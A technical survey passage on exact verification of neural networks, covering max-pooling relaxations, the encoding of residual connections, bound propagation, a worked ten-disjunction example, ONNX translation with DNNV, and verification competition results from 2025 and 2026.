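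In this test Ti-Lin did at least as well as MaxLin on every network, whereas MaxLin had larger radii in the earlier test. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the splits. Once the solver has chosen a ReLU's phase, the ReLU's output is exactly 0 or equal to its input, so MaxLin no longer benefits from allowing for a loose ReLU bound. They also describe Hybrid-Lin, which uses MaxLin's plane while any ReLU before the pooling unit is undecided and Ti-Lin's once all of those ReLUs have exact upper bounds.

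The paper doesn't report how many subproblems the solver visited. Timeouts fell from 48.1% to 27.2% on Conv_MaxPool when Ti-Lin replaced the original planes. Fewer splits could explain the drop, but so could faster calculation for each subproblem. For the five-layer digit network, the reported percentages of images that Ti-Lin proved robust and images that timed out add up to 112%, so the timeout figures either contain errors or don't measure the share of images that timed out.

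This search would not be exact even with unlimited time, because it splits only ReLUs. After it has fixed the phase of every ReLU, the output of a relaxed pooling unit can still differ from the true maximum of its inputs. A complete version would also have to split the pooling units, and no test here measures how many of those splits a tighter plane avoids.

Xiao and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN on networks in which they had rewritten max-pooling with ReLUs. With a pixel change of 0.008 on Conv_MaxPool, it proved 56.8% of the images robust, while Ti-Lin proved 65.4% on the original network. On a second digit classifier with a pixel change of 0.03, α,β-CROWN proved 15% and Ti-Lin proved 50%. The rewriting turned each 2×2 pooling layer into three ReLU layers, one more than a comparison tree needs. Splitting the rewritten network's ReLUs can eventually settle every pooling choice, but within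 the time limits this did not make up for the looser bounds.

### Use in complete verifiers

MN-BaB, a complete verifier based on PRIMA's joint constraints, uses PRIMA's bound for max-pooling. α,β-CROWN has its own pooling planes, which it adjusts while computing bounds. Neither the MaxLin paper nor the 2025 Ti-Lin paper reports that the developers of a complete verifier have adopted its planes. For the experiments in both papers, the researchers modified the verifiers themselves.

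Ostrovsky and colleagues came closest to using a new bound in an exact search. They added their three planes to the part of Marabou that computes bounds by linear programming, and CNN-ABS used the result in a complete procedure. They did not rerun the queries with the older planes, so it is unclear how many of CNN-ABS's proofs depended on the new planes.

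## Residual connections as shared variables

A residual connection, also called a skip connection or shortcut, adds the input of a group of layers to the group's output. The result is y = F(x) + x, where F stands for the bypassed layers. Residual connections make very deep networks trainable, and image classifiers of the ResNet family use them throughout. The addition is linear, so Tjeng and colleagues need no 0/1 variable for it. However, a translator must use the same variable for x as the input to F and as the term added to F(x).

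### A block as constraints

In a typical ResNet block, F is a convolution, a ReLU and a second convolution, and another ReLU follows the addition. With one value per layer, such a block might be:

- p = 3x − 2
- h = max(p, 0)
- f = −h + 1
- y = f + x
- z = max(y, 0)

The variable x appears in the first and fourth lines. For x = 1, the block gives p = 1, h = 1, f = 0, y = 1 and z = 1.

The addition adds one variable and one equation per value, or 16,384 of each for 16 channels of 32×32 values. A translator can avoid them by merging the addition into F's last layer, which here gives y = −h + 1 + x. The query then has the same number of variables and equations as without the connection.

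The shortcut adds no disjunctions, since both come from ReLUs that the block would have without it. But it shifts and widens the range of y = x + F(x), which can change whether the last ReLU is stable. Suppose x lies between 1 and 2. If F(x) lies between −0.5 and 0.5, a ReLU applied to F(x) alone would be unstable, but y is at least 0.5, so its ReLU is stably active. If F(x) lies between −1.5 and −0.5, a ReLU applied to F(x) alone would be stably inactive, but the interval for y runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so its ReLU is unstable under these bounds.

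The shortcut cannot always copy x, because F may change the size of the image or the number of channels. *Layer Pruning via Fusible Residual Convolutional Block for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses average pooling on the shortcut when the block shrinks the image and a 1×1 convolution when the number of channels changes. Both operations are affine, so the addition is still one equation. For example, if the 1×1 convolution computes 2x₁ − x₂ from two channels, the equation becomes y = f + 2x₁ − x₂.

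If F is a single convolution, it can absorb the shortcut. For a row of values and the kernel (1, 2, 1), adding the input to the output is the same as using the kernel (1, 3, 1). *RMNet* (Meng, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes RepVGG, a network design that uses this to merge a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution and an identity shortcut into one 3×3 convolution after training. This merger is not possible if F contains a ReLU.

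Some networks concatenate F(x) and x instead of adding them, so the next layer receives both as separate channels. As with flattening, the translator reuses the existing variables and adds no equations. *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Design Patterns* (2016) points out that summing channels and then applying a filter gives the same result as applying the filter to each channel and then summing. A network that adds F(x) and x is therefore equivalent to one that concatenates them and uses the same weights for both halves in the next layer.

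A shortcut can also skip many layers. *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (2024) describes a ReLU network for compressed sensing, which means recovering a signal from a small number of measurements. Every hidden layer has a skip connection with the first layer, so the first layer's variables appear in equations throughout the query. The researchers found these connections critical to the network's correctness in all but the easiest settings. The connections add nonzero coefficients to the query but no extra cases for the verifier to check.

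### Two copies of one value

Let F(x) = −ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. The query contains:

- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- r = max(x, 0)
- y = x − r

If x is negative, y = x, and otherwise y = 0. The output therefore lies between −1 and 0, so no input satisfies y ≥ 0.5.

Suppose the translator creates new variables for the input of every layer but doesn't connect them to the existing ones. The input to F is then a separate variable x′ that has the same bounds as x but no other link to it, so r = max(x′, 0). Setting x = 1 and x′ = −1 gives y = 1, and setting x = −1 and x′ = 1 gives y = −2. The output appears to range from −2 to 1, and y ≥ 0.5 becomes satisfiable, for instance with x = 0.5 and x′ = 0.

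No case split can remove this solution, because it satisfies every constraint in the query exactly. Running the original network on x = 0.5 gives y = 0, which shows that the counterexample is false, but the verifier still cannot prove the property from this query. The mistake only adds behaviours, so any proof that succeeds remains valid.

Copying a variable x to a new variable x′ is harmless if the query also contains the equation x′ = x. According to Wu and colleagues, Marabou's preprocessor merges variables that it finds to be equal, so it can remove such copies before the search starts.

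### Bounds where two branches meet

Interval arithmetic ignores the dependence between x and r, even when the query encodes it. It computes bounds of 0 and 1 for r, then treats x and r as independent and computes bounds of −2 and 1 for y = x − r. These bounds are valid, and the solver can still refute y ≥ 0.5 from the constraints. But they make a ReLU after the addition appear unstable even though y is never positive, which adds an unnecessary disjunction to the query.

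The error grows with depth. In a chain of ten such blocks, the true output still lies between −1 and 0, because every block after the first leaves its input unchanged. But each block lowers the interval's lower bound by 1, so the final interval runs from −11 to 1.

Backward substitution can do better. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) extends it from chains of layers to any acyclic graph. The method is implemented in auto_LiRPA, the library used by α,β-CROWN. The algorithm starts at the output with the coefficient 1. It replaces each node with a linear bound in terms of the node's inputs, and adds the new coefficients to any that those inputs already have. It uses a counter to ensure that it processes each node only after every later node that uses its output.

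In the example, replacing y gives x the coefficient 1 and r the coefficient −1. The algorithm then processes r before x. An upper bound on y needs a lower line for r, which here is r ≥ x. Replacing r with x adds −1 to the coefficient of x, making it 0, which proves y ≤ 0. If the algorithm had replaced x with its bounds separately on each branch, the same line would have given only y ≤ 1 + 1 = 2.

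With the lower line r ≥ 0, the coefficient of x stays 1, so y ≤ 1. How much of the link is preserved therefore depends on the lower line. α,β-CROWN adjusts its lines by gradient ascent and could reach r ≥ x here. For the lower bound on y, the upper side of the triangle, r ≤ (x + 1)/2, gives y ≥ (x − 1)/2 ≥ −1.

Adding coefficients at shared nodes also keeps the computation small. Meng and colleagues note that a network of n residual blocks has about 2ⁿ paths from input to output, since each block can send a value through F or around it. Sixteen blocks give 65,536 paths, but the algorithm processes each node only once per output bound.

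Other verifiers use zonotopes, which write each value as a constant plus a weighted sum of symbols that range from −1 to 1, so values that share a symbol remain dependent on each other. Here x = e₁, and a common approximation of the ReLU is r = 0.5e₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e₂, where e₂ covers the approximation error. Subtracting r from x gives y = 0.5e₁ − 0.25 − 0.25e₂, which lies between −1 and 0.5.

| Method | Bounds on y |
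|---|---|
| True range | −1 to 0 |
| Exact query with unlinked copies | −2 to 1 |
| Interval arithmetic | −2 to 1 |
| Backward substitution with r ≥ 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Zonotope | −1 to 0.5 |
| Backward substitution with r ≥ x | −1 to 0 |
| Linear program with the full triangle | −1 to 0 |

Only the last two methods refute y ≥ 0.5 without a case split.

### Carrying x through a chain of layers

Some verifiers accept only a list of layers in which each layer reads the one before it. Neurify, for example, expects convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers, all with ReLUs. In *DNNV*, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer describe a utility that turns a graph of operations into such a list. They name residual structures among the features that can make a benchmark challenging for verifiers, but none of their paper's seven network simplifications removes a residual connection.

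An exact rewriting exists. *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Design Patterns* already observed that a layer can pass a channel along if it has an extra filter that copies the channel. Meng and colleagues use this to convert trained residual networks into plain ones, which run faster and are easier to prune. Their conversion works as follows:

1. The first convolution in F gets one extra filter per input channel. Its weight is 1 at the centre of that channel and 0 everywhere else, so it outputs x.
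2. If batch normalization follows, its scale and shift for the extra channels are √(σ² + ε) and μ, which makes it return its input.
3. The ReLU leaves the copies unchanged, provided that x is not negative.
4. The last convolution reads the copies with weight 1 and so adds x to F's output.

In the block at the start of this section, the first layer would compute p = 3x − 2 and q = x. The ReLUs return h = max(p, 0) and c = max(q, 0), and the second layer computes y = −h + 1 + c.

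In a standard ResNet, x is never negative because the previous block ends with a ReLU. The extra ReLUs that copy x are therefore always active and add no cases, though 16 channels of 32×32 values need 16,384 of them for each ReLU layer inside F. The verifier needs the bound x ≥ 0, because a tool that records negative lower bounds for ReLU outputs may treat all the copies as unstable.

In MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, blocks have ReLUs only in the middle, so x can be negative. For the extra channels, Meng and colleagues replace the ReLU with a parametric ReLU whose slope for negative inputs is 1, which returns its input unchanged. A verifier that supports only ReLUs needs the shift form or the sign form from the rewriting of max-pooling. The shift form adds no cases but requires a lower bound on x. Without one, the translator has to use the sign form,

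x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

For 16,384 values that can have either sign, the rewriting adds 32,768 unstable ReLUs. Each value has two cases, so the number of phase combinations can grow by a factor of up to 2¹⁶³⁸⁴. These cases are unnecessary because the network carries x past F in all of them. Further ReLU layers inside F add units but no more cases, since both parts of x are nonnegative after the first layer.

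The small example already needs a split that the shared variable avoids. In chain form it becomes

- r = max(x, 0)
- a = max(x, 0)
- b = max(−x, 0)
- y = a − b − r.

At x = 0, the triangle relaxation allows a = 0.5 while b and r are 0, which gives y = 0.5. The solver therefore cannot refute y ≥ 0.5 until it splits on the sign of x. With the shared variable, the same relaxation proves y ≤ 0 without splitting.

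The table gives the counts for each form. The rows for carrying x come on top of the addition itself.

| Operation, per value | New variables | New linear equations | New disjunctions | Phases per disjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with shared x | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Addition merged into F's last layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Concatenation | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Carrying x ≥ 0 through a ReLU layer | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
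| Carrying x of either sign through a ReLU layer | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

### Marabou's inferred graph and the Decima scheduler

Backward substitution requires information about which layer feeds which, but a user may give the solver only a list of constraints. Marabou 2.0 tries to reconstruct the network from this list. According to Wu and colleagues, it builds a directed acyclic graph of layers and records each layer's weights, its source layers and the variables that represent its units.

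In the three-line query above, the constraint r = max(x, 0) implies that r comes after x, and y = x − r implies that y comes after both. The layer of y therefore has two source layers, which is how a residual connection appears in the graph.

If the reconstruction succeeds, Marabou recomputes bounds over the graph at every new state of the search, by default with backward substitution. If it fails, Marabou searches without these bounds. The query remains exact because the constraints stay the same.

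Wu and colleagues illustrate the feature with Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on computing clusters. A job consists of stages, some of which need the results of others, so it forms a graph. Decima computes a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each stage. Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, give the formula as

eᵢ = g(Σ f(eⱼ)) + xᵢ,

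where xᵢ holds the stage's own features, the sum runs over its neighbours in the graph, and f and g are small networks. The addition of xᵢ is a residual connection around g. Other parts of Decima read the same variables again. A summary network takes in all the features and embeddings, and its result helps to determine each stage's score. Writing out the whole computation gives a network of more than 100 layers, while verifiers at the time typically handled fewer than 20.

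Such a network is hard to represent in ONNX, so the researchers wrote its constraints by hand through Marabou's Python interface. Marabou then inferred a feed-forward structure with residual connections and used it to compute bounds. The researchers checked the network for strategy-proofness, meaning that users cannot get their jobs scheduled earlier by misstating the resources they need. The property held for the vast majority of the job profiles they examined, but Marabou also found violations.

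For these deep networks, Wu, Barrett and colleagues added a backward pass that starts from the negated property. It tightens each layer's bounds with linear programs, and the next forward pass uses the tightened bounds. With residual connections, the backward pass must tighten all later layers that read a layer's output before it reaches that layer. The researchers therefore sort the graph in advance, which serves the same purpose as the counters in auto_LiRPA. If the repeated passes don't settle the query, they encode Decima's leaky ReLUs as a MILP, which makes the procedure complete.

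They also checked sequences of scheduling decisions, where sharing variables matters on a larger scale. A query about two decisions contains the network twice, once for the cluster before the first decision and once for the cluster after it. An encoding that keeps only the second network is smaller, but it omits the constraints on which inputs lead to the first decision, so it can produce false counterexamples, much like the unlinked copies of x. Encoding both networks in full avoids this but doubles the disjunctions. Removing a finished stage affects only the embeddings in its own job, so they let the second network reuse the variables of all other jobs and the disjunctions that define them.

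### Skip connections in current verifiers

In Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 verification competition, α,β-CROWN's developers list residual connections and general computation graphs among the structures the tool supports. Several other tools have entered benchmarks with residual networks. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) includes one called cifar100_tinyimagenet_resnet, and later editions list cifar100 and tinyimagenet separately. Marabou entered the combined benchmark in 2022 and both separate ones in 2024. In 2025, CORA and PyRAT, which both use zonotopes, entered the two separate benchmarks, while nnenum did not. Entering a benchmark shows little about how many of its queries a tool can solve.

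Supporting residual connections still takes programming work. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method for computing CROWN's bounds under secret sharing, in which several parties compute with pieces of the data that individually reveal nothing. The current version covers only fully connected ReLU networks. A residual addition would need no new cryptography or communication, because each party can add its own pieces. But the program would have to follow the skip connections and merge the bounds from different branches.

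No published count appears to settle whether residual networks have more unstable units than plain networks of equal size. Tjeng and colleagues verified a residual classifier with 107,496 units but had no plain network of that size to compare it with. Interval arithmetic does not settle the question either, because the interval for F(x) + x is as wide as those for F(x) and x combined, which makes instability more likely, but adding x can also move the interval away from 0. Training also gives the two kinds of network different weights.

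Equal size may not be a fair basis for comparing residual and plain networks. When Meng and colleagues trained 133-layer networks to sort small photographs into 100 classes, the ResNet reached 79.57% accuracy, while the RepVGG network, which becomes a plain chain of layers after training, reached 41.38%. It is easier to compare networks that compute the same function. Converting a ResNet into a plain network with their method adds only ReLUs with nonnegative inputs, so both versions have the same number of unstable units if the bounds on the original units are the same.

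## Counting the case splits of a complete network

This table collects the counts for every layer covered so far:

| Layer, per output value | New variables | New linear equations | New disjunctions | Phases per disjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, fully connected layer or average pooling | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Batch normalization, folded | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Batch normalization, not folded | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
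| Flattening or concatenation | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Residual addition | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Stable ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Unstable ReLU, leaky ReLU or absolute value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Clip | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Sign | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2, or 3 if sign(0) = 0 |
| Rounding | 1 | 0 | 1 | one per possible result |
| Max-pooling over k inputs | 1 | 0 | 1 | k |
| Max-pooling over k inputs, rewritten with ReLUs | 3(k − 1) | 2(k − 1) | k − 1 | 2 |

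Multiplying together the number of phases in each disjunction of a query gives the maximum number of complete phase combinations a solver might have to check. Even for a small network, this product can be far from the work the solver actually does.

### A network with ten disjunctions

The network has four inputs between −1 and 1. A convolution with kernel (1, 0, −1), padding 1 and no bias comes first, followed by a batch normalization that computes 0.5z + 1 and a ReLU. A residual connection then adds the input, and a second ReLU follows. Max-pooling takes the larger value of each pair, and the output is the sum of the two results. The property is that the output always stays below 5.6. The query is:

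- input region: −1 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for i = 1 to 4
- convolution: z₁ = −x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₃, z₃ = x₂ − x₄ and z₄ = x₃
- normalization: nᵢ = 0.5zᵢ + 1
- first ReLU: rᵢ = max(nᵢ, 0)
- residual addition: sᵢ = rᵢ + xᵢ
- second ReLU: tᵢ = max(sᵢ, 0)
- max-pooling: m₁ = max(t₁, t₂) and m₂ = max(t₃, t₄)
- output: o = m₁ + m₂
- negated property: o ≥ 5.6

The equations for z₁ and z₄ have only one term because the other nonzero weight multiplies a padding zero. The layers add 23 variables, 13 equations and 10 disjunctions. Each disjunction has two phases, so there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of phases.

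Interval arithmetic gives these bounds:

| Value | i = 1 | i = 2 | i = 3 | i = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zᵢ | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 | −1 to 1 |
| nᵢ | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| rᵢ | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| sᵢ | −0.5 to 2.5 | −1 to 3 | −1 to 3 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| tᵢ | 0 to 2.5 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2.5 |
| mᵢ | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | – | – |

The output therefore lies between 0 and 6. The bounds on sᵢ are exact here because the kernel's middle weight is 0, so rᵢ does not depend on xᵢ.

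The normalization raises every n to at least 0, so the first four ReLUs are stably active. Two of the lower bounds are exactly 0, and a tool that rounds its bounds outward might record a tiny negative number there and treat those two units as unstable. Otherwise rᵢ = nᵢ, and all the affine layers merge into four equations:

- s₁ = x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1
- s₂ = 0.5x₁ + x₂ − 0.5x₃ + 1
- s₃ = 0.5x₂ + x₃ − 0.5x₄ + 1
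- s₄ = 0.5x₃ + x₄ + 1

Six disjunctions remain, with 64 combinations. The translator can pool before applying the second ReLU layer, since only the pooling layer uses that layer's outputs. Let p₁ = max(s₁, s₂) and p₂ = max(s₃, s₄), then m₁ = max(p₁, 0) and m₂ = max(p₂, 0). Interval arithmetic bounds both p₁ and p₂ between −0.5 and 3, so both ReLUs are unstable. The two pooling units are also unstable, which leaves 16 combinations.

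Linear programming removes one more disjunction. Because p₁ is at least s₁ and at least s₂,

3p₁ ≥ 2s₁ + s₂ = 2.5x₁ − 0.5x₃ + 3 ≥ 0.

The ReLU on p₁ is therefore stably active. The same calculation for the other pair gives 3p₂ ≥ x₂ + 2.5x₃ + 3 ≥ −0.5. At x₂ = x₃ = −1 and x₄ = −2/3, p₂ equals −1/6, so this ReLU stays unstable.

| Form of the query | New variables | Equations | Disjunctions | Combinations |
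|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 23 | 13 | 10 | 1,024 |
| Normalization folded into the convolution | 19 | 9 | 10 | 1,024 |
| Stable ReLUs merged with the affine layers | 11 | 5 | 6 | 64 |
| Pooling before the last ReLU | 9 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| Linear programming bounds on p₁ and p₂ | 8 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

### Why the product overstates the work

A smaller input region leaves fewer unstable units. If each input may lie between −ρ and ρ, interval bounds for the same network give:

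| ρ | Unstable ReLUs as written | Combinations as written | Combinations with pooling first |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1/2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| above 1/2, up to 2/3 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| above 2/3, up to 1 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| above 1, up to 2 | 6 | 256 | 64 |
| above 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 256 |

Many of the remaining combinations are contradictory. With ρ = 1 and the ReLUs before the pooling, only 22 of the 64 can occur, ignoring those that hold only on the boundary between cases. The first window allows 4 of its 8 combinations, because s₁ and s₂ are never both negative, and if exactly one is negative, the pooling unit must select the other. The second window allows 6, because s₃ and s₄ can both be negative, in which case t₃ and t₄ tie at 0 and either pooling phase holds. Of the resulting 4 × 6 = 24 combinations, two cannot occur because the windows share inputs: s₁ can be negative only if x₂ is positive,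 while s₃ and s₄ can both be negative only if x₂ is below −0.5.

A solver also discards subproblems before it has fixed every phase. In the version that pools first, interval arithmetic allows an output of 6, and even the tightest relaxation of each separate unit allows about 5.89, so the query needs a split. The solver can proceed as follows:

1. If p₁ = s₁, then m₁ is at most 2.5 and m₂ is at most 3. The output is at most 5.5, and the solver discards this case.
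2. If p₁ = s₂, interval arithmetic still allows 6, so the solver also splits on p₂.
3. If p₁ = s₂ and p₂ = s₄, then m₂ is at most 2.5, and the output is again at most 5.5.
4. If p₁ = s₂ and p₂ = s₃, the upper side of the ReLU triangle gives m₁ ≤ (6/7)(s₂ + 0.5) and m₂ ≤ (6/7)(s₃ + 0.5). Since s₂ + s₃ = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.5x₄ + 2 is at most 5, the output is at most 36/7, or about 5.14.

The solver proves the property with three cases and never splits on a ReLU. Starting with a ReLU would have wasted a split, because the upper bound in its active phase is the same as before the split.

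The count can also increase without any change in the function. A stable ReLU with input n between 0.5 and 1.5 outputs n, which equals 1 + ReLU(n − 1) − ReLU(1 − n). Both of these ReLUs are unstable. Relusplitter, a benchmark generator by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, uses the same principle to destabilize stable units, producing an equivalent network whose property is harder to verify. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues used 120 queries that included such networks alongside the originals. Two tools solved all 120, and PyRAT solved 94.

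### Networks with up to 107,496 ReLUs

The best early evidence on large networks comes from Tjeng and colleagues. Their largest network was a residual classifier for small colour photographs, with nine convolutional layers in four blocks followed by two fully connected layers. It had 107,496 ReLUs, which they describe as several orders of magnitude more than any complete verifier had handled before. They let each pixel change by up to 8/255 and gave the solver 20 minutes per image on eight processor cores.

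On average, bounds fixed 96,122 of the ReLUs as always active and 9,468 as always inactive, leaving 1,906 (1.8%) unstable. Those units have 2¹⁹⁰⁶ combinations of phases, a number with 574 digits, but the solver explored a mean of 41 nodes per image, where each node is one linear program in the search tree. At least half the images needed no branching, 95% needed at most three nodes, and the maximum was 5,022. The solver ran out of time on 0.31% of the images.

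Their other networks show how little the total number of ReLUs predicts:

| Network | Pixel change | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Mean nodes | Most nodes | Timeouts | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 0.1 | 500 | 298 (60%) | 4,641 | 29,887 | 16.45% | 312 s |
| Digits, small convolutional, adversarial training | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 (11%) | 750 | 50,360 | 3.00% | 136 s |
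| Digits, small convolutional, provable training | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 (2.5%) | 1.9 | 1,387 | 0% | 3.5 s |
| Digits, large convolutional, provable training | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 (0.6%) | 8.2 | 20,784 | 0.01% | 46 s |
| Colour photographs, residual, provable training | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 (1.8%) | 41 | 5,022 | 0.31% | 15 s |

The network with 500 ReLUs was the hardest, even though it had fewer unstable units than the two largest networks. A much larger share of its units was unstable, and the solver could not rule out any wrong label before the search. On the residual network, the solver ruled out an average of about seven of the nine wrong labels beforehand.

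Other residual networks of this size may be harder to verify. Provable training, which minimises an upper bound on the worst-case error, tends to make units stable. It also removed most of the residual network's accuracy, and the network misclassified 73% of the unmodified test images. A more accurate network of the same size could have many more unstable units.

Tjeng and colleagues also measured the effect of restricting the input region. For the small digit classifier with provable training, they computed the bounds over all possible images instead of only the allowed changes to one image. The mean number of nodes rose from 1.9 to 650, and the mean time rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. These times exclude the computation of the bounds, which took about an hour but was done once for all the images.

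In the 500-unit network, setting the smallest 80% of first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of second-layer weights to zero also reduced timeouts from 16.45% to 3.23%. The test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

### From an ONNX file to a query

An ONNX file stores a network as a graph of operations. The worked network would have nodes for convolution, batch normalization, ReLU, addition, max-pooling and the final sum. An importer translates the nodes one at a time, each after its inputs. If it does not recognise an operation, it cannot build the query.

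Verifiers differ in which operations they recognise. When Shriver and colleagues introduced DNNV, Marabou and VeriNet each supported 12 ONNX operations, nnenum supported 15 and the ERAN family of tools 22. DNNV supported 31, enough to read the image classifiers VGG16 and ResNet34. It connects a network file to any of 13 verifiers in these steps:

1. It simplifies the graph by replacing unsupported operations with equivalent, more common ones.
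2. It rewrites the property in a form that the chosen verifier accepts.
3. It translates both into the verifier's own input format and runs the verifier.
4. If the verifier reports a counterexample, DNNV runs the network on it to check that it violates the property.

Folding batch normalization is one of the simplifications. The DNNV paper's diagram of this fold leaves out the small constant ε, so anyone reimplementing it should use the ONNX definition.

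The second step can change the network as well. Some verifiers accept only robustness properties, which require one label to have the highest score. For these verifiers, DNNV adds layers after the output that classify each result as a violation or not. In the worked network, a final layer could output the scores 5.6 − o and 0, and the property would then hold exactly when the first score is always higher.

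Shriver and colleagues report that DNNV raised the verifiers' support for existing benchmarks from 30% to 74%. A verifier counts as supporting a benchmark if it can run on it, even if it times out on every query.

Some later tools build the translation into the verifier. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, converts models and specifications into an intermediate representation and separates constraint generation from solving. Agate, by David Shriver, combines the network and the specification into a single model whose output shows whether the query has a solution. Its 2026 version could not handle operations whose output shape depends on the input values, such as dynamic slicing.

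Benchmark designers also rewrite networks before any verifier reads them. One 2026 benchmark consists of two-level lattice networks, which have several parallel paths. Many tools accept only fully connected layers, so the designer combined the paths into one fully connected network whose weights are mostly zero. Another benchmark checks an aircraft controller against a linear model of it, so the property relates the output to the input. The specification language could not express such a property at the time, so the designers added a skip connection that copies the inputs to the output.

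### Testing the translated query

A translator can be tested on single inputs. For x = (1, 1, 1, −1), the worked network gives s = (1.5, 2, 3, 0.5), m = (2, 3) and an output of 5. The tester fixes the four input variables at these values and poses three queries:

- With no condition on the output, the query must have a solution. If it has none, some constraint excludes real behaviour of the network. A big-M constant that is too small can cause this.
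- With o ≤ 4.999, it must have no solution. If the translator forgot the inequalities in the pooling phases, m₁ could equal 1.5 instead of 2, and the solver would find an output of 4.5.
- With o ≥ 5.001, it must have no solution either. An unlinked copy of x in the residual connection could make a larger output possible.

The tester should compute the bounds for the whole input region before fixing the inputs. Otherwise almost every unit becomes stable, and the test skips the disjunctions and constants it was meant to check.

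Asymmetric inputs are better at revealing mistakes. Suppose the translator has flipped the kernel to (−1, 0, 1). At x = (1, 1, 1, −1) the output changes from 5 to 3.5, which reveals the mistake, but the all-zero input gives 2 with either kernel, and an input of four ones gives 4.5 with either. The set should also include inputs for every phase and for the padded borders.

An exact query can show that two piecewise-linear networks agree everywhere to within a chosen tolerance, which testing on single inputs can't do. The query encodes the original and the rewritten network with shared input variables, and the solver searches for an input at which their outputs differ by more than the tolerance. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows a specification to refer to several networks, so a user can now write such a query in the standard format. The proof still depends on the importer that reads both files, so running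 the original network independently remains useful.

ACT compares the values from ordinary runs with its computed bounds. If a value falls outside its bounds, some part of the verifier is wrong. Two competition benchmarks test whole tools in a similar way. SAT ReLU encodes 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, as networks, so the correct answers are known. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find.

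In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues penalised SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier, for 14 answers on SAT ReLU, and NeuralSAT for 8 on SoundnessBench. Agate received 955 penalties across the main track. Shriver attributes Agate's poor result partly to a last-minute bug in post-search processing that made its counterexamples invalid.

Rerunning counterexamples catches errors of this kind but not false proofs. The organizers can penalise a claimed proof only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT's result on vision transformers is therefore hard to judge. It claimed proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a valid counterexample to ACT's claims, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images for which an attack could find one, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on two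 other benchmarks.

### Residual and pooling benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Seven of the 2026 benchmarks are the most relevant to convolutional classifiers and detectors with residual connections or max-pooling. The last column gives the largest number of queries that any one tool solved, either with a proof or with a counterexample:

| Benchmark | Residual | Max-pooling | Size | Queries | Solved by the best tool |
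|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cifar100 | yes | no | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 160 |
| tinyimagenet | yes | no | 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 178 |
| yolo | yes | no | 52×52 colour images | 72 | 66 |
| vggnet16 | no | yes | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 |
| traffic_signs_recognition | no | yes | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 36 |
| cctsdb_yolo | yes | yes | 0.1 million parameters | 39 | 39 |
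| collins_aerospace | yes | yes | 1.8 million parameters | 6 | 6 |

α,β-CROWN had the best or joint best result on all of these except tinyimagenet, where it solved 177 queries and Vibecheck solved 178. Vibecheck came second overall. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, and it received no penalties in the main track.

More tools now attempt these networks. Kaulen and colleagues list only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT as entrants in the 2025 traffic-sign and yolo benchmarks. Those two benchmarks and vggnet16 were in the extended track that year. In 2026, all three were in the regular track, which requires votes from at least half of the participants.

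Failures fall into different groups. A tool may not be able to read the network, or it may read it and then run out of time or memory. Comparing each tool's list of benchmarks with the results sorts the 13 tools of 2026 as follows:

| Benchmark | Solved at least one query | Entered but solved none | Did not enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| cifar100 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| tinyimagenet | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| yolo | 5 | 2 | 6 |
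| vggnet16 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| traffic_signs_recognition | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| cctsdb_yolo | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| collins_aerospace | 5 | 1 | 7 |

A tool that solved at least one query can evidently read the network, so most of its other failures probably come from limited time, memory or precision. For example, PyRAT solved one of 45 traffic-sign queries. A tool's absence from a benchmark suggests that it doesn't support the network, but its developers may also have chosen not to enter. If a tool entered but solved nothing, the reason is unclear, because the competition gives zero points whether a tool times out, crashes or answers "unknown". ACT, NNV, n2v, nnenum and SuperSimple all entered vggnet16 without solving any queries, and the scores don't show whether they could read its max-pooling layers.

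The tools' own descriptions are also an unreliable guide to what they support. Bright's developers say that it handles fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs and do not mention residual connections, yet it solved 122 queries on cifar100 and 140 on tinyimagenet. NNV solved all 39 queries on cctsdb_yolo, although cctsdb_yolo is missing from its list.

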